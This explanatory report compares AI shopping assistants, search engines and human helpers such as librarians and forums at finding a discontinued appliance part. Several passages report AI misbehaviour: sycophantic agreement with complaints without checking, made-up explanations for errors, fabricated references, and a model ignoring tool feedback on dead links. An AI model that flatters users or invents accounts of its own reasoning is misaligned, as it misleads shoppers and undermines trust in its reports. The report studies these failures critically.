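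ExcluIR, a collection of queries that ask for one thing while excluding another, provides a more direct test of "not this one". *E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) ran 3,452 of these queries against about 90,000 documents. One query asks for the location of Friday Harbor Airport "without bringing up Dayton International Airport". The right document appeared in the top five results about 94% of the time, but the document the user had excluded also appeared there for 73% to 89% of queries, depending on the embedding model.

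Their remedy scores each page twice, once against the full query and once against the excluded part alone, and subtracts a share of the second score from the first:

score = similarity to the full query − β × similarity to the excluded part.

Suppose Brackwell & Tarn's page scores 0.90 on the full query and 0.95 on the shop's name, while another dealer's page scores 0.80 and 0.20. Brackwell & Tarn comes first when β is 0, but raising β to 0.3 lowers its score to 0.615 (0.90 − 0.285) and the other dealer's to 0.74 (0.80 − 0.06), which puts the other dealer first.

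In the experiment, a β of 0.3 reduced the share of queries with the excluded document in the top five to between 39% and 54%, and barely affected how often the search found the right document. A β of 1 removed nearly all the excluded documents but also lost many of the right ones. One reason is that a good page may mention the excluded thing in passing. A forum post that warns against Brackwell & Tarn and names a dealer with real paddles is what the owner needs, but a heavy penalty would push it down the list.

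Letting a language model reorder the results also helps. *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a combination of three ordinary search methods, which passed 10.8% of NevIR pairs without reordering. When Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, graded the top 20 results for how well each met the condition in the query, the share rose to 59.0%. The reordered results still failed about four pairs in ten.

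An assistant's model can do similar filtering when it reads the search results, so commercial assistants, which none of these tests included, may handle exclusions much better than the search systems tested. If the rejected shop has a known web address, it is even simpler to have ordinary software remove every result from that address before the model receives the list.

Poor handling of exclusions matters most when the user has rejected a real shop, for example because it is fraudulent or sells the wrong paddle. If the model invented Brackwell & Tarn, a search will probably find no pages about it, so a repeat of the name is more likely to come from the conversation.

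### Agreeing without checking

Companies train models partly on ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. This can lead to sycophancy, where a model goes along with the user whether or not the user is right. An assistant may therefore respond to a complaint with an apology such as "You're right, that shop does not exist" without having checked.

An assistant's agreement is informative only if it would have disagreed with a mistaken complaint. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant accepts 95% of justified complaints and 80% of unjustified ones. If half of all complaints are justified, about 54% of those it accepts are justified (0.95/1.75), so the owner learns almost nothing from the apology. This matters because the owner could be wrong. Brackwell & Tarn may be a real shop that the owner could not find on Google, in which case the assistant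 has withdrawn the only good lead.

Laban and colleagues cite *Are You Sure?* (Laban and others, 2023), an earlier experiment in which models performed worse after a user challenged their answers. The models must therefore have abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that models stick to wrong answers after feedback. Both could be true, because a model can abandon a right answer under pressure and also fail to correct a wrong one. The tasks and models also differed. Neither result concerns shopping, so the evidence that sycophancy makes assistants keep naming bad sellers is weaker than the evidence about exclusions or long conversations.

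Asking the assistant to think again has a related weakness, because a model that rereads its own answer has no more information about the BM-210 than when it wrote it. Rao and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Alkaissi and McFarlane in which ChatGPT supplied five references for a medical topic, all with titles that did not exist. When the researchers asked again, it gave the same titles with different years and new database numbers, which belonged to unrelated papers. That version of ChatGPT could not look anything up. An assistant with search need not repeat this behavior, but if it answers the complaint without searching, it has little more to go on than ChatGPT did.

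### Why the model's explanation is not evidence

Users often ask why the assistant recommended a shop that does not exist, such as Brackwell & Tarn. It might reply that the shop closed recently or that it relied on an outdated directory. The model produces this explanation like any other text, by writing something that fits the conversation. It has no record of how its parameters led to the shop's name. If the old search results are still in the conversation, it can check them for the name, but it can also write a convincing explanation without checking.

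An assistant's false explanation for an error can cause a new one. If it says that a shop it made up "closed in March", the user may spend an evening looking for whoever bought the stock. Amani et al. and Rao et al. traced bad links through search records and web archives rather than relying on the model's own account. A user can similarly check whether the shop's name appears on any page the assistant cited. If it does not, the model may have supplied the name itself, or the name may have come from a search result that the answer did not cite.

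### Feedback that a model can act on

The clearest example of a model failing to correct itself comes from an early trial in which Rao and colleagues gave their link-checking tool to gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The model called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. Forty-eight fabricated links persisted through up to 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of the links in the model's final answers were dead.

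The tool gave far better feedback than a shopper usually does. It responded every time, identified the exact link that was wrong, and was almost always right. Clear and accurate feedback still fails if the model does not use it, and this may also be happening to a user who writes "that link is dead" for the fifth time.

The stronger models in the same study replaced nearly all their dead links. GPT-5.1 finished within three rounds on 87% of questions and never took more than six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically took four, mostly because it had more links to check. These models had a definite verdict on each link and could search for a replacement. An assistant told only "That shop doesn't exist" has neither a definite verdict nor a replacement unless it runs a search.

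The comparison is limited because the trial with gpt-5-nano was preliminary, the questions came from academic and professional experts, and a dead link is much easier to confirm than a dishonest shop. But it suggests that the choice of model matters. If a small, fast model doesn't correct its answer after a complaint, switching to a stronger model may help more than rewording the complaint.

Training can also make a model more likely to abandon a bad choice. *C3* (2026) compares two agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop, that were told to buy a large black women's top for less than $40. One agent kept its first candidate, repeatedly selected an option that did not meet the request and bought it anyway. The other, trained with a method that rewards good intermediate steps, went back to the search page, refined its query and bought a top that met the request. This single example was chosen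 to illustrate the method, so it does not show how often either agent recovers.

Even tests based on real shoppers leave out what happens when a customer tells the assistant it is wrong. *MMShopBench* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 289 conversations that customers had with a shopping assistant at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in June and July 2026. The customers took a median of four turns to state all their requirements, often using photographs. This makes the test more realistic than most shopping tests, but the customers are only refining their requests. The researchers also removed every case for which they could find no suitable product on the platform. An assistant that never says "not found" would therefore lose no points, although failing to say so is a large part of the problem with the BM-210.

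No published test seems to follow a product search through several rejected answers. A useful test would include cases where the assistant invents a shop, where the user wrongly rejects a real shop, and where nobody sells the product. It would also record whether the assistant searched again after each rejection.

### What helps

Starting a new conversation is probably the most useful step after the assistant has given a bad answer or two. Laban and colleagues recommend it, and they tested some alternatives on two older OpenAI models. The scores below are averages out of 100 for four kinds of task.

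| How the model received the details | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| In one message, as originally written | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| In one message, as a list | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Over several messages | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Over several messages, each repeating all earlier details | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| Over several messages, then all again in a final message | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Restating everything at the end of the old conversation recovered about half of the loss. Putting the same list in a new conversation recovered nearly all of it, which suggests that the leftover text caused much of the loss. Handa and Azad found that restating everything could recover the whole loss with some search methods, so the advantage of starting again may be smaller for an assistant that searches, though it takes the user little effort.

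Laban and colleagues also suggest asking the assistant to summarize what the user has said and pasting the summary into the new conversation. For shopping, the user should first delete anything that came from the assistant, such as a price or a claim that the part is still on sale. It seems better to leave out the name of an invented shop, because the model or the search tool may repeat it. If the rejected shop is real, the user may have to name it, preferably with its web address.

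The new request should ask for a live check and say that finding nothing is acceptable. The owner might write: "Find a new kneading paddle for a Norvane BM-210. Open each product page now, and list only shops whose page names this model. Tell me which pages you could not open. If no shop qualifies, answer 'not found'." A part number or the measurements of the old paddle would also help by giving the assistant something new to search for.

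The assistant may not follow the instruction. It can say it has checked a page when it has not, so the owner should open the link and look for the model number before paying. If a shop blocks the assistant, the best answer it can give is that it could not open the page.

Telling the assistant it may answer "not found" removes some of the pressure to guess, but the evidence for this approach is mixed. Asking for caution worked on most models in Fractl's test but not in Luo and Chen's, where several pages supported the fake brand. The instruction is therefore more likely to stop the assistant from inventing a shop than to protect the buyer from a well-prepared scam. It may also make the assistant give up too soon. A "not found" answer is more useful if it lists the searches the assistant ran and the shops it could not check, so the buyer can try those shops directly.

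## How search engines handle the same queries

An ordinary search engine lists only pages it has found on the web, so it does not make up an address for the BM-210 paddle. It returns dead links less often than ChatGPT, though both rates are low for everyday questions. Search engines also have serious failures, including listing fraudulent shops and low-quality reviews. Nobody seems to have tested whether search engines or AI assistants are better at finding a shop that sells a given product.

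### What an index can return

A search engine works from an index, a record of the pages its crawlers have visited. Suppose a crawler follows a link from a repair forum to Brackwell & Tarn's page for the paddle. The shop's server sends the page, and the search engine stores its address and text. When someone searches for "BM-210 kneading paddle", the engine finds matching pages in the index and ranks them. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019), engines usually rank pages by their relevance to the query and their importance. The engine then lists the addresses it has stored, without generating new ones.

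This rules out fabricated links, but the user can still get a stale link, a mismatched product or a fraudulent shop.

The user of a search engine has to judge the results, which takes longer than reading one answer but makes some mistakes easier to see. In the tests reported in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026), Google's first page had about nine ordinary results on average. If all nine titles name other machines, the owner can tell within seconds that none fits. An assistant that receives the same nine pages may recommend the closest match.

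A page of plainly unsuitable results is also evidence that the part is hard to find. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some shop sells the paddle, and that a search would show that shop 70% of the time. If the owner searches and finds nothing suitable, the chance that such a shop exists falls to about 23% (0.15/0.65). Trying another search engine is worthwhile because the results differ. When Grossman and colleagues compared Google with Bing on 100 queries, the lists had an average similarity of 0.14, where 0 means nothing in common and 1 means identical. If Bing independently had the same 70% chance of showing the shop, a second failure would lower the chance that the shop exists to about 8%. The real figure is probably higher, because a shop that one engine misses is more likely to be missing from the other.

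Google sometimes shows a banner warning users that it has found no good match. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, ran 1.4 million queries three times between October 2023 and September 2024. About 1% produced a warning banner, and roughly 98% of those banners were of this kind. The queries came from social media posts, so the share for shopping may be different, but such warnings seem to be rare in ordinary search too. Their rarity matters less there than in AI search, because users can see how poor the results are.

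### Dead links compared

Ahrefs and SE Ranking, which sell search-marketing software, have compared dead links in AI answers and ordinary search results. The table shows the share of links that returned a 404 error.

| Source of the links | Ahrefs | SE Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.38% | 1.22% |
| Perplexity | 0.87% | Not tested |
| Gemini | 0.86% | Not tested |
| Copilot | 0.54% | Not tested |
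| Google's AI Mode | Not tested | 0.87% |
| Google's AI Overviews | Not tested | 0.56% |
| Google's ordinary results | 0.84% | 0.65% |

In *New Study*, Law (2025) describes Ahrefs' research on 16 million addresses. For the figures in the table, Ahrefs took links from its database of AI answers and looked up each page's most recent status in its crawler's records. The baseline came from the top 20 results of 400,000 Google searches.

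The crawler had records for only 62% of ChatGPT's links. An invented address is less likely to be in those records because no page ever existed there. The 2.38% dead-link rate is therefore probably too low. If 5% of the links without a record were dead, ChatGPT's overall rate would be about 3.4%.

*ChatGPT is twice as likely to lead users to broken links* (Deda, 2025) reports that SE Ranking gave ChatGPT 100,000 prompts, ran 100,000 Google searches on the same subjects and requested every page that came up. The company left out pages that refused access, which were 9% of ChatGPT's links and 16% of Google's ordinary results. This may have excluded shops more often than other sites.

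In both tests, ChatGPT's links were two to three times as likely to be dead as Google's ordinary results. The absolute difference is small, at roughly one extra dead link in every 65 by Ahrefs' figures and one in every 175 by SE Ranking's. At a rate of 0.65%, a page of ten results has about a 6% chance of containing at least one dead link, but a dead link does less harm in a list because the user can try the next result.

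Ahrefs' best-known figure, that AI assistants send people to missing pages 2.87 times as often as Google, comes from another test. For that test, Ahrefs looked at addresses people had clicked, and counted a page as missing if its title contained "404" or "not found". By that measure, 1.01% of ChatGPT's addresses and 0.15% of Google's led to missing pages. To get 2.87, Ahrefs averaged the rates of six assistants, giving Mistral's 6,760 addresses as much weight as ChatGPT's 8.3 million. Pooling all the assistants' addresses gives a rate of 0.88%, nearly six times Google's. Neither number describes a typical assistant well, because ChatGPT accounted for 93% of the missing pages.

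The index seems to matter more than whether a language model writes the answer. Law suggests that Gemini and Perplexity have almost the same rate of dead links as Google's ordinary results because they take links from Google's index. In SE Ranking's test, AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its results, had slightly fewer dead links than the ordinary results.

Invented addresses can spread across the web, but they don't normally enter a search engine's index. Deda reports that ChatGPT sent visitors to about 70 nonexistent pages on SE Ranking's website within three months, and other websites had linked to around 20 of them. A crawler that follows such a link receives an error, so it has no page to add to the index.

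Neither company reported product pages separately. AgenticShop found a far higher rate of dead links in ChatGPT's product recommendations, and ordinary search probably also returns more dead links for products, since product pages are often short-lived. Redirects may hide part of this problem. In SE Ranking's test, 5.75% of Google's ordinary results redirected to another address, compared with 0.79% of ChatGPT's links. The test did not show how many of these redirects led to the right page.

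### Fraudulent shops in results and advertisements

Shimamura, Matsugaya and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Black-hat SEO based fake E-commerce scam groups from their redirectors*, analyzed 692,865 fake shops that reached Japanese buyers through search results. The Japan Cybercrime Control Center had collected them between May 2022 and December 2024. The scam works as follows:

1. Criminals break into an honest organization's website and install malicious software.
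2. The software gives search engines a site map that lists made-up product pages.
3. The search engine visits these pages and indexes them as part of the honest website.
4. When a shopper clicks one of them in the search results, the software redirects the shopper to a fake shop.

The search result shows an honest organization's web address, so checking the address before clicking does not help. The organization may not notice either. Shimamura and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 99.8% of such pages redirected visitors only if they came from a search engine, so someone who typed the address directly would see nothing wrong.

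Some of these shops take an order, tell the customer that the item is out of stock and offer a refund through a payment app. The code they send transfers money from the customer to the criminals. Japanese authorities reportedly put the losses at more than 680 million yen in about 5,500 cases, or roughly 124,000 yen per case.

Karasawa, Takeshige and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Classification Accuracy* that fake shops still reach the top results for searches that include words such as "official", "deep discount" and "in stock", which someone looking for a scarce product would naturally use. Their software searched repeatedly for fake shops. With a fixed list of search terms, it found no new websites after the first round. When it took new terms from the suspicious pages it had found, it reached about 7.6 times as many websites. Some of these were probably genuine, since the software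 had wrongly flagged three of eight genuine pages in a small check. The experiment still suggests that anyone who monitors the same few searches will soon stop finding new scams.

Advertisements also lead people to fraudulent shops. Google removed 602 million ads associated with scams and suspended 4 million accounts, according to its *Ads Safety Report* for 2025. Search Engine Land's *Gemini helped Google block more than 99% of bad ads* reports that Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads of all kinds and stopped more than 99% of violating ads before they ran. Since 1% of 8.3 billion is 83 million, tens of millions of bad ads may still have run before Google removed them. The percentage excludes scam ads that Google never recognized. These figures cover all of Google's advertising, not just search.

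None of this gives the share of ordinary product searches that lead to a fraudulent shop, so there is no search figure to compare with Podqi's test of assistants, in which 9% of answers contained a risky website. A fake shop can also cause harm differently in search results and in assistants' answers. *GEOHunter* (2026) notes that search spam tries to raise the rank of pages that people may then visit, whereas text aimed at AI systems can work without any human reading it. A scam page ranked ninth in search results might attract few clicks but still supply the only shop that an assistant names.

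### Reviews written to rank well

Search engines also struggle with pages that exist mainly to earn commission. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of the problem. For about a year, until September 2023, the researchers repeatedly searched for the "best" product in 7,392 categories, from headphones to anvils. They used Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results.

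The researchers looked for affiliate links, which pay a website when its readers click through to a shop or buy something. These appeared on 29% of the pages from Google and 42% of those from Bing, but on only 2.35% of pages in a large collection from the web. Some of this gap is to be expected, because people who search for the best anvil want reviews, and reviews often carry affiliate links. A simple research search engine is a fairer comparison, and 18% of the pages it returned for the same queries had affiliate links. On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links, and review pages with affiliate links used more repetitive language than other pages.

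The researchers also classified the websites that appeared most often, because an affiliate link does not make a review dishonest. They judged 4 of the 45 most frequent sites in Google's results to be outright spam and another 7 to be "review farms", which publish many low-effort reviews.

The study did not show a steady decline, despite its title. Google's ranking updates often removed spam sites, but some later returned. By the end, Google's results seemed to contain somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start, although text quality had fallen in all three search engines.

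These results are more than three years old, and later evidence covers other subjects. Robertson and colleagues began their searches the month after this study ended and continued through five more Google updates. The average quality score of the websites in the results rose only from 0.782 to 0.792 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score measures how reliable a website is as a source of information, not the quality of its product reviews. Google also had a banner warning that results might be unreliable, but it appeared for only about 0.02% of queries. The banner was gone by September 2024, although many of the same queries still returned poor websites.

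Low-quality reviews matter more for choosing headphones than for locating a spare part. They affect AI assistants too, because assistants often choose products from the same kinds of pages, and the user may never see how superficial the original review was.

### Choosing a product with each kind of search

In two experiments, people made the same product decisions with either ordinary or AI search. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) describes one that took place at Microsoft Research in spring 2023. The researchers asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service that needed a car with plenty of cargo space for its length. Each person compared five pairs of SUVs. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a search engine built on Bing or a tool based on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences without searching the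 web or giving links.

The first four pairs were easy for the AI tool. The last pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The tool often gave its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made a roomy car look small.

| | Ordinary search | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Searches per decision | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choice, easy pairs | 92% | 95% |
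| Right choice, difficult pair | 93% | 47% |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The AI tool halved the time without reducing accuracy on the easy pairs, but people rarely questioned its mistakes. Of its 51 users, 30 asked only one question about the difficult pair. All 23 who received a wrong answer chose the wrong car, and all 7 who received a right answer chose the right one. On average, the AI tool's users and the search engine's users rated their results about equally reliable.

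The researchers chose a car that they knew would cause trouble, so the 47% is not an error rate for AI search. With these scores, ordinary search leads to better decisions overall if more than about 6% of comparisons are like the 4Runner's, because those cases then outweigh the AI tool's three-point lead on the easy pairs. That lead could easily be due to chance, so the true threshold may be even lower.

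In another experiment, with 120 people and an older model, the tool marked a number in red when the model had assigned it a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult pair, 26% of people chose correctly without marks, 53% with red marks, and 58% when the tool also marked more certain numbers in green. The marks prompted many people to search again and did not significantly reduce satisfaction.

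This is good evidence that specific warnings help, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first about the difficult pair, so a second search usually fixed the error. If a shopping assistant marked Brackwell & Tarn's price as doubtful, a second search might not find anything more accurate. Spatharioti and colleagues also caution that a model's probabilities don't always reliably indicate whether it is right. Even with the marks, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car.

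AI search did better in a larger experiment. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making* describes 1,503 Americans who used either ChatGPT or Google to choose the best of three smartphones or theme parks by criteria the researchers set. The ChatGPT users were faster and more accurate. For theme parks, where the information was harder to find, 59% of them chose correctly, compared with 39% of the Google users.

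The experiments' results are compatible, because an assistant can keep people from making mistakes when it has the right facts and mislead them when it doesn't. The Nuremberg study also found that ChatGPT's users seldom checked its answers, as only 12% visited another website, compared with 73% of Google's users. Both experiments asked people to choose between named options, so neither tested whether people could find an honest shop with the product in stock.

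### AI summaries among the results

Search engines are becoming harder to compare with assistants because Google now combines the two. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues found AI Overviews on 51.5% of a representative set of searches, but only 17.4% of short product searches such as "star lamp projector galaxy". Questions produced them more often than keywords did. The owner of the bread machine is therefore more likely to see an AI Overview after typing "where can I buy a paddle for my BM-210?" than after typing "BM-210 kneading paddle".

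In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) searched for product recommendations from a location in the Netherlands in September 2026 and recovered an AI Overview from 38% of their Google searches. This does not show that summaries have become more common for products, because the queries and the country were different.

An AI summary can rely on different pages from the search results listed beneath it. Grossman and colleagues ran the same product searches on Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini, which is the closest thing to a direct comparison. For the short product searches, the web addresses in the AI Overview and the ordinary results had an average overlap of 0.08, which means two lists of ten would share only one or two addresses. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites an audit of 55,393 queries in which nearly 30% of the websites cited by AI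 Overviews were missing from the first page of results. A user therefore cannot always check the summary against the results below it.

Ordinary results were also more stable. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same searches twice, the overlap between runs was 0.78 for ordinary results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. They did not check whether the pages offered the right product, so these figures show how much the systems differ, not which is more accurate.

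One example from their data shows how a summary can present a claim from a single bad page as the answer. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview included the claim that Paul had won. It cited several sources, but the claim appeared in only one, a post from a satirical sports account. In an ordinary list of search results, that post would have been one result among several, with its source visible.

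The systems also differ in how strongly they recommend products. In the study by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended products. Gemini did so in 7% and AI Overviews in 2%, though AI Overviews still called a product the best in 48% of cases.

European law now treats ChatGPT as a search engine for some purposes. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated it a Very Large Online Search Engine, so OpenAI must address systemic risks, including risks to online shoppers, and submit to independent audits. Grossman and colleagues note that Google users who want only the list of results can remove the AI summary by opening the "Web" tab or adding "-AI" to the query.

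## How librarians and other human helpers handle the same queries

Ideally, a librarian asked for a BM-210 paddle would ask several questions before searching, and would tell the owner plainly if the search failed. Librarians do not always work this way. Estimates of how often they answer factual questions correctly range from 34% to 94%, and much of that variation seems to reflect how hard the questions were. Nobody seems to have measured how often librarians, forum members or shop staff find a product that someone wants to buy.

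### The reference interview

A reference interview is the conversation in which a librarian works out what someone needs. The textbook chapter *Reference Librarianship* divides it into the initial question, clarification, the choice of sources, the search and the follow-up. The Reference and User Services Association (RUSA), part of the American Library Association, has guidelines for these conversations. Its *Documents by Topic* page lists the 2023 version among its current standards. A Chinese-language blog post, *RUSA 參考與資訊服務提供者行為指南 2023年更新版* (2024), reproduces the English text with a translation.

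According to the guidelines, people seldom end the conversation with the question they started with. They may ask only what they think a librarian can answer, or what they are comfortable telling a stranger. The librarian therefore works through several steps:

1. **Find out what the person needs.** The librarian listens to the whole request, asks open and closed questions, then restates the request and asks the person to confirm it.
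2. **Search.** The librarian asks what the person has already tried and invites more details as the search goes on.
3. **Show the source.** The librarian shares the search screen and explains the choice of sources and search terms.
4. **Check the results.** The librarian compares them with what the person needs, changes the search if necessary, and helps the person judge whether the information is accurate, current and reliable.
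5. **Finish or refer.** The librarian confirms that the person has what they need. If the request is beyond the library, the librarian explains this and helps to find a suitable specialist or organization.

An earlier draft, RUSA's *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers 2022* (2022), suggests questions such as "Where have you already looked?" It also advises librarians to check the request for spelling and factual errors. This is particularly useful for spare parts, because one wrong digit in a part number can ruin the search.

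Suppose the owner of the bread machine asks a librarian for "a paddle for my Norvane". The librarian asks for the model number, which the owner reads from the plate on the machine. The owner has already tried three websites, so the librarian skips those and looks for the part number in the manual or a parts diagram. That number may be out of date. *My part is no longer available! What do I do now?*, a page from the parts seller AppliancePartsPros, explains that manufacturers sometimes withdraw a flawed part and later replace it with a new design, whose description lists the parts it replaces. The librarian should therefore check whether a newer part has replaced the old one.

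A dealer may have the paddle even if no website does. The appliance maker Haier tells customers that a dealer may have a discontinued appliance left in stock, but that the company cannot confirm which dealers do, so customers have to contact them themselves. The librarian could call a dealer or give the owner the phone number. If the dealer has no paddle either, the librarian can say they found none, list the part numbers and dealers they tried so the owner doesn't have to repeat those searches, and suggest a repair shop.

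A busy librarian may do much less than this. The guidelines do not require anyone to call shops, and libraries limit the work they take on. St. Louis Public Library's *Reference Policy*, for example, excludes appraisals, so someone wanting to know the value of a used bread machine would have to ask elsewhere.

### How often librarians are right

The best-known estimate of librarians' accuracy comes from covert tests that Peter Hernon and Charles McClure published in 1986. *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected* (Tewell, 2010) describes the method. Graduate students posed as library users at 26 American libraries and asked 15 factual or bibliographic questions at each. All the libraries belonged to a federal program that gave them the government documents containing the answers. Staff answered 241 of the 390 questions correctly, or 62%. Hernon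 and McClure combined this result with earlier covert studies, in which accuracy was between 50% and 62%, and proposed a "55 percent rule".

Staff gave wrong information in 64% of the 149 failures in this test, said they did not know in 20%, and claimed in 15% that the library had no source for the answer, although it should have had one. About 95 of the 390 questions (24%) therefore received wrong information. The 64% is roughly comparable to the "hallucination rate" that Artificial Analysis publishes for AI models, which was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison is loose because the librarians could look things up and the models could not, but it suggests that people also find it hard to say "I don't know".

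Saxton and Richardson reached a much more favorable result in 2002. They took a random sample of questions that library users had actually asked, instead of inventing a test, and found that librarians answered more than 90% accurately, according to *Peer review of chat reference transcripts* (Pomerantz, Luo and McClure, 2006). That paper's account is fair-minded, even though McClure had an interest in the matter as one of the two researchers behind the 55% rule.

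What counted as accurate is less clear. Pomerantz and colleagues write that an answer had to be complete and correct, without a referral. But *Google Meets eBay* (Kenney, McGovern and colleagues, 2003) describes Richardson's result as the share of questions for which librarians provided "an accurate source or strategy". Under that looser definition, a librarian who sent the owner to a good parts website would have succeeded even if the website had no paddle.

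Both results could be right even under the same definition, because everyday questions are easier than those in the covert tests. If librarians answered 97% of routine questions correctly and 55% of difficult ones, they would score 90% overall when about five questions in six were routine. These figures are only illustrative, but other studies show the same effect of difficulty. *Whatever Happened to "Always Cite the Source?"* (Agosto and Anderton, 2007) compares a telephone test by Partin, who asked easy questions such as what a nautical mile is, with one by Dilevko and Dolan, who asked about topics in the news, such as whether a particular fuel additive could legally be sold in Canada. For their own test, Agosto and Anderton phoned the 25 largest public library systems in the United States and Canada with five simple questions.

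| Study | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dilevko and Dolan | Difficult, about current topics | 34% |
| Hernon and McClure | Factual, with answers in government documents | 62% |
| Partin | Easy | 81% |
| Saxton and Richardson | Real questions from library users | More than 90% |
| Agosto and Anderton | Easy | 94% |

Agosto and Anderton also cite Andrew Hubbertz, who argues that so many covert tests gave results near 55% because researchers often dropped questions that nearly everyone or nearly nobody answered correctly, which pushed the average toward the middle. The accuracy figures are therefore better for comparing libraries that received the same questions than for predicting whether a librarian will answer a particular question correctly. Finding a discontinued paddle is probably more like the difficult questions than the easy ones.

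The telephone test also found that library staff often fell short of the guidelines. They gave no source for 69% of their answers and offered to find more information in only 6 of the 125 calls. One person gave the population of the United States as that of Montana. Another, when the caller wanted the French word for "chiropractor", gave the translation of "aromatherapy" and asked, "Does this sound right?" A real caller would not know whether it was right. AI search assistants usually provide links that the user can check, though the linked page may not support the claim.

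Librarians answer factual questions online fairly well. *Not Dead Yet!* (Radford and Connaway, 2013) examined random samples of conversations in which librarians answered questions by chat or instant message. The share of factual questions that received a correct and complete answer with a citation rose from 78% in 2004–2006 to 90% in 2010. These percentages appear to cover about 181 of the 243 factual questions in the earlier sample and 168 of the 179 in the later one. If none of the remaining questions received such an answer, the rates would be lower, at 58% and 84%, but the improvement would be larger.

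Pomerantz and colleagues studied a similar service in North Carolina, where 38 participating librarians each reviewed 12 conversations and judged the quality to be high overall. The local librarians were more engaged with users than the outside company's staff who shared the work, but no more skilled at research. The reviewers helped to run the service they were assessing, so this is weaker evidence than an independent check of the answers. None of these studies reported product-finding queries separately.

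### Paid researchers at Google Answers

Google Answers, which ran from April 2002 until the end of 2006, let people pay a freelance researcher to answer a question. According to Kenney and colleagues, the asker paid a 50-cent fee and offered a price of at least $2. One of more than 800 researchers vetted by Google could then reserve the question for a limited time and answer it. The researcher received 75% of the price and Google kept the rest.

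Under this system, askers who received a bad answer could request clarification, reject the answer so that another researcher could try, or ask for a refund. They could also rate the answer, and Google could dismiss researchers who received too many poor ratings. A researcher who guessed therefore risked losing both the payment and future work. This resembles the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose for AI tests, although a researcher who found nothing might also have gone unpaid.

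Any registered user could also comment on a question for free. A former researcher wrote in Information Today (2002) that these comments alone sometimes answered the question. Askers then requested refunds because the paid answer had added little.

The service was quick by human standards. Edelman (2004), in *Earnings and Ratings at Google Answers*, analyzed more than 40,000 questions and answers and found that half of the answered questions got a response within three hours. Fewer than 3% of rated answers received fewer than four stars out of five. However, not everyone left a rating, and Google's staff decided whether to refund dissatisfied askers.

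High ratings did not necessarily mean good answers. Kenney and colleagues at Cornell University put 24 questions to both Google Answers and Cornell's reference staff. Other Cornell librarians rated the answers without knowing who had written them. These judges gave the Google researchers an average of 2.7 out of 5, whereas users who had rated answers in Google's database had given each one five stars. Cornell's staff scored slightly higher overall, but not significantly so, and the Google researchers scored higher on half of the questions. The judges may have favored the kind of answer that librarians write.

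Ratings would probably be more informative for the question about the bread-machine paddle than for one about history, because an owner who rings the recommended shop learns within minutes whether it has the part. But if the shop then sends the wrong paddle, the owner may already have given the answer five stars.

The Cornell study also shows what human help costs. The easiest questions took library staff an average of 15 minutes, or $10.56 in pay and benefits, compared with the $2 that Kenney and colleagues offered on Google Answers. Questions of medium difficulty cost $16.05 at Cornell and $5 on Google Answers. Even in 2003, a librarian's time on a moderately difficult question cost nearly as much as the $18.50 paddle. These figures leave out overhead. No one on Google Answers accepted two of the difficult questions at $10, so Kenney and colleagues had to raise the offers to $50 and $100.

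### Forums and specialist shops

In a thread on the Straight Dope message board, *Finding parts for "discontinued" vacuum cleaner?*, volunteers handled a request much like the one for the paddle. Someone needed a brush for an old Hoover vacuum cleaner and gave a part number from the manual. Several websites listed the part, but none had it in stock.

Another member suspected that the model number was incomplete. If the machine was a U6311-930, the member wrote, it seemed to need a different brush, which one website offered for $20. The asker checked the vacuum cleaner and confirmed the longer number, explaining that someone had read out the shorter one over the phone. But when the asker called the seller, that brush was unavailable too, because it had been discontinued in May 2008. Members had already suggested trying a repair shop, and one now listed several around Cleveland, where the asker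 was looking.

The member who recommended the $20 brush made the same mistake as many AI search assistants by relying on a page that offered a part the shop could not supply. But the member made the advice conditional on the model number and told the asker to ring first. The member had also corrected the asker's part number, and the seller then corrected the member's claim about stock. The asker did not find a brush through the thread, but did get the right part number, rule out a seller and learn of somewhere else to look.

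This is one example, and many requests on forums may get no reply or a wrong one. Some evidence suggests that volunteers can do well, though it isn't about product searches. *Wikipedia Reference Desk quality analyzed* (Phoebe, 2010) reports a study by Pnina Shachaf of a page where anyone could ask or answer questions. The volunteers did as well as traditional library services, or better, on most measures of quality. A mistaken answer on an open forum also stays visible to people who may know better, whereas only one person sees a wrong answer in a private chat with an assistant.

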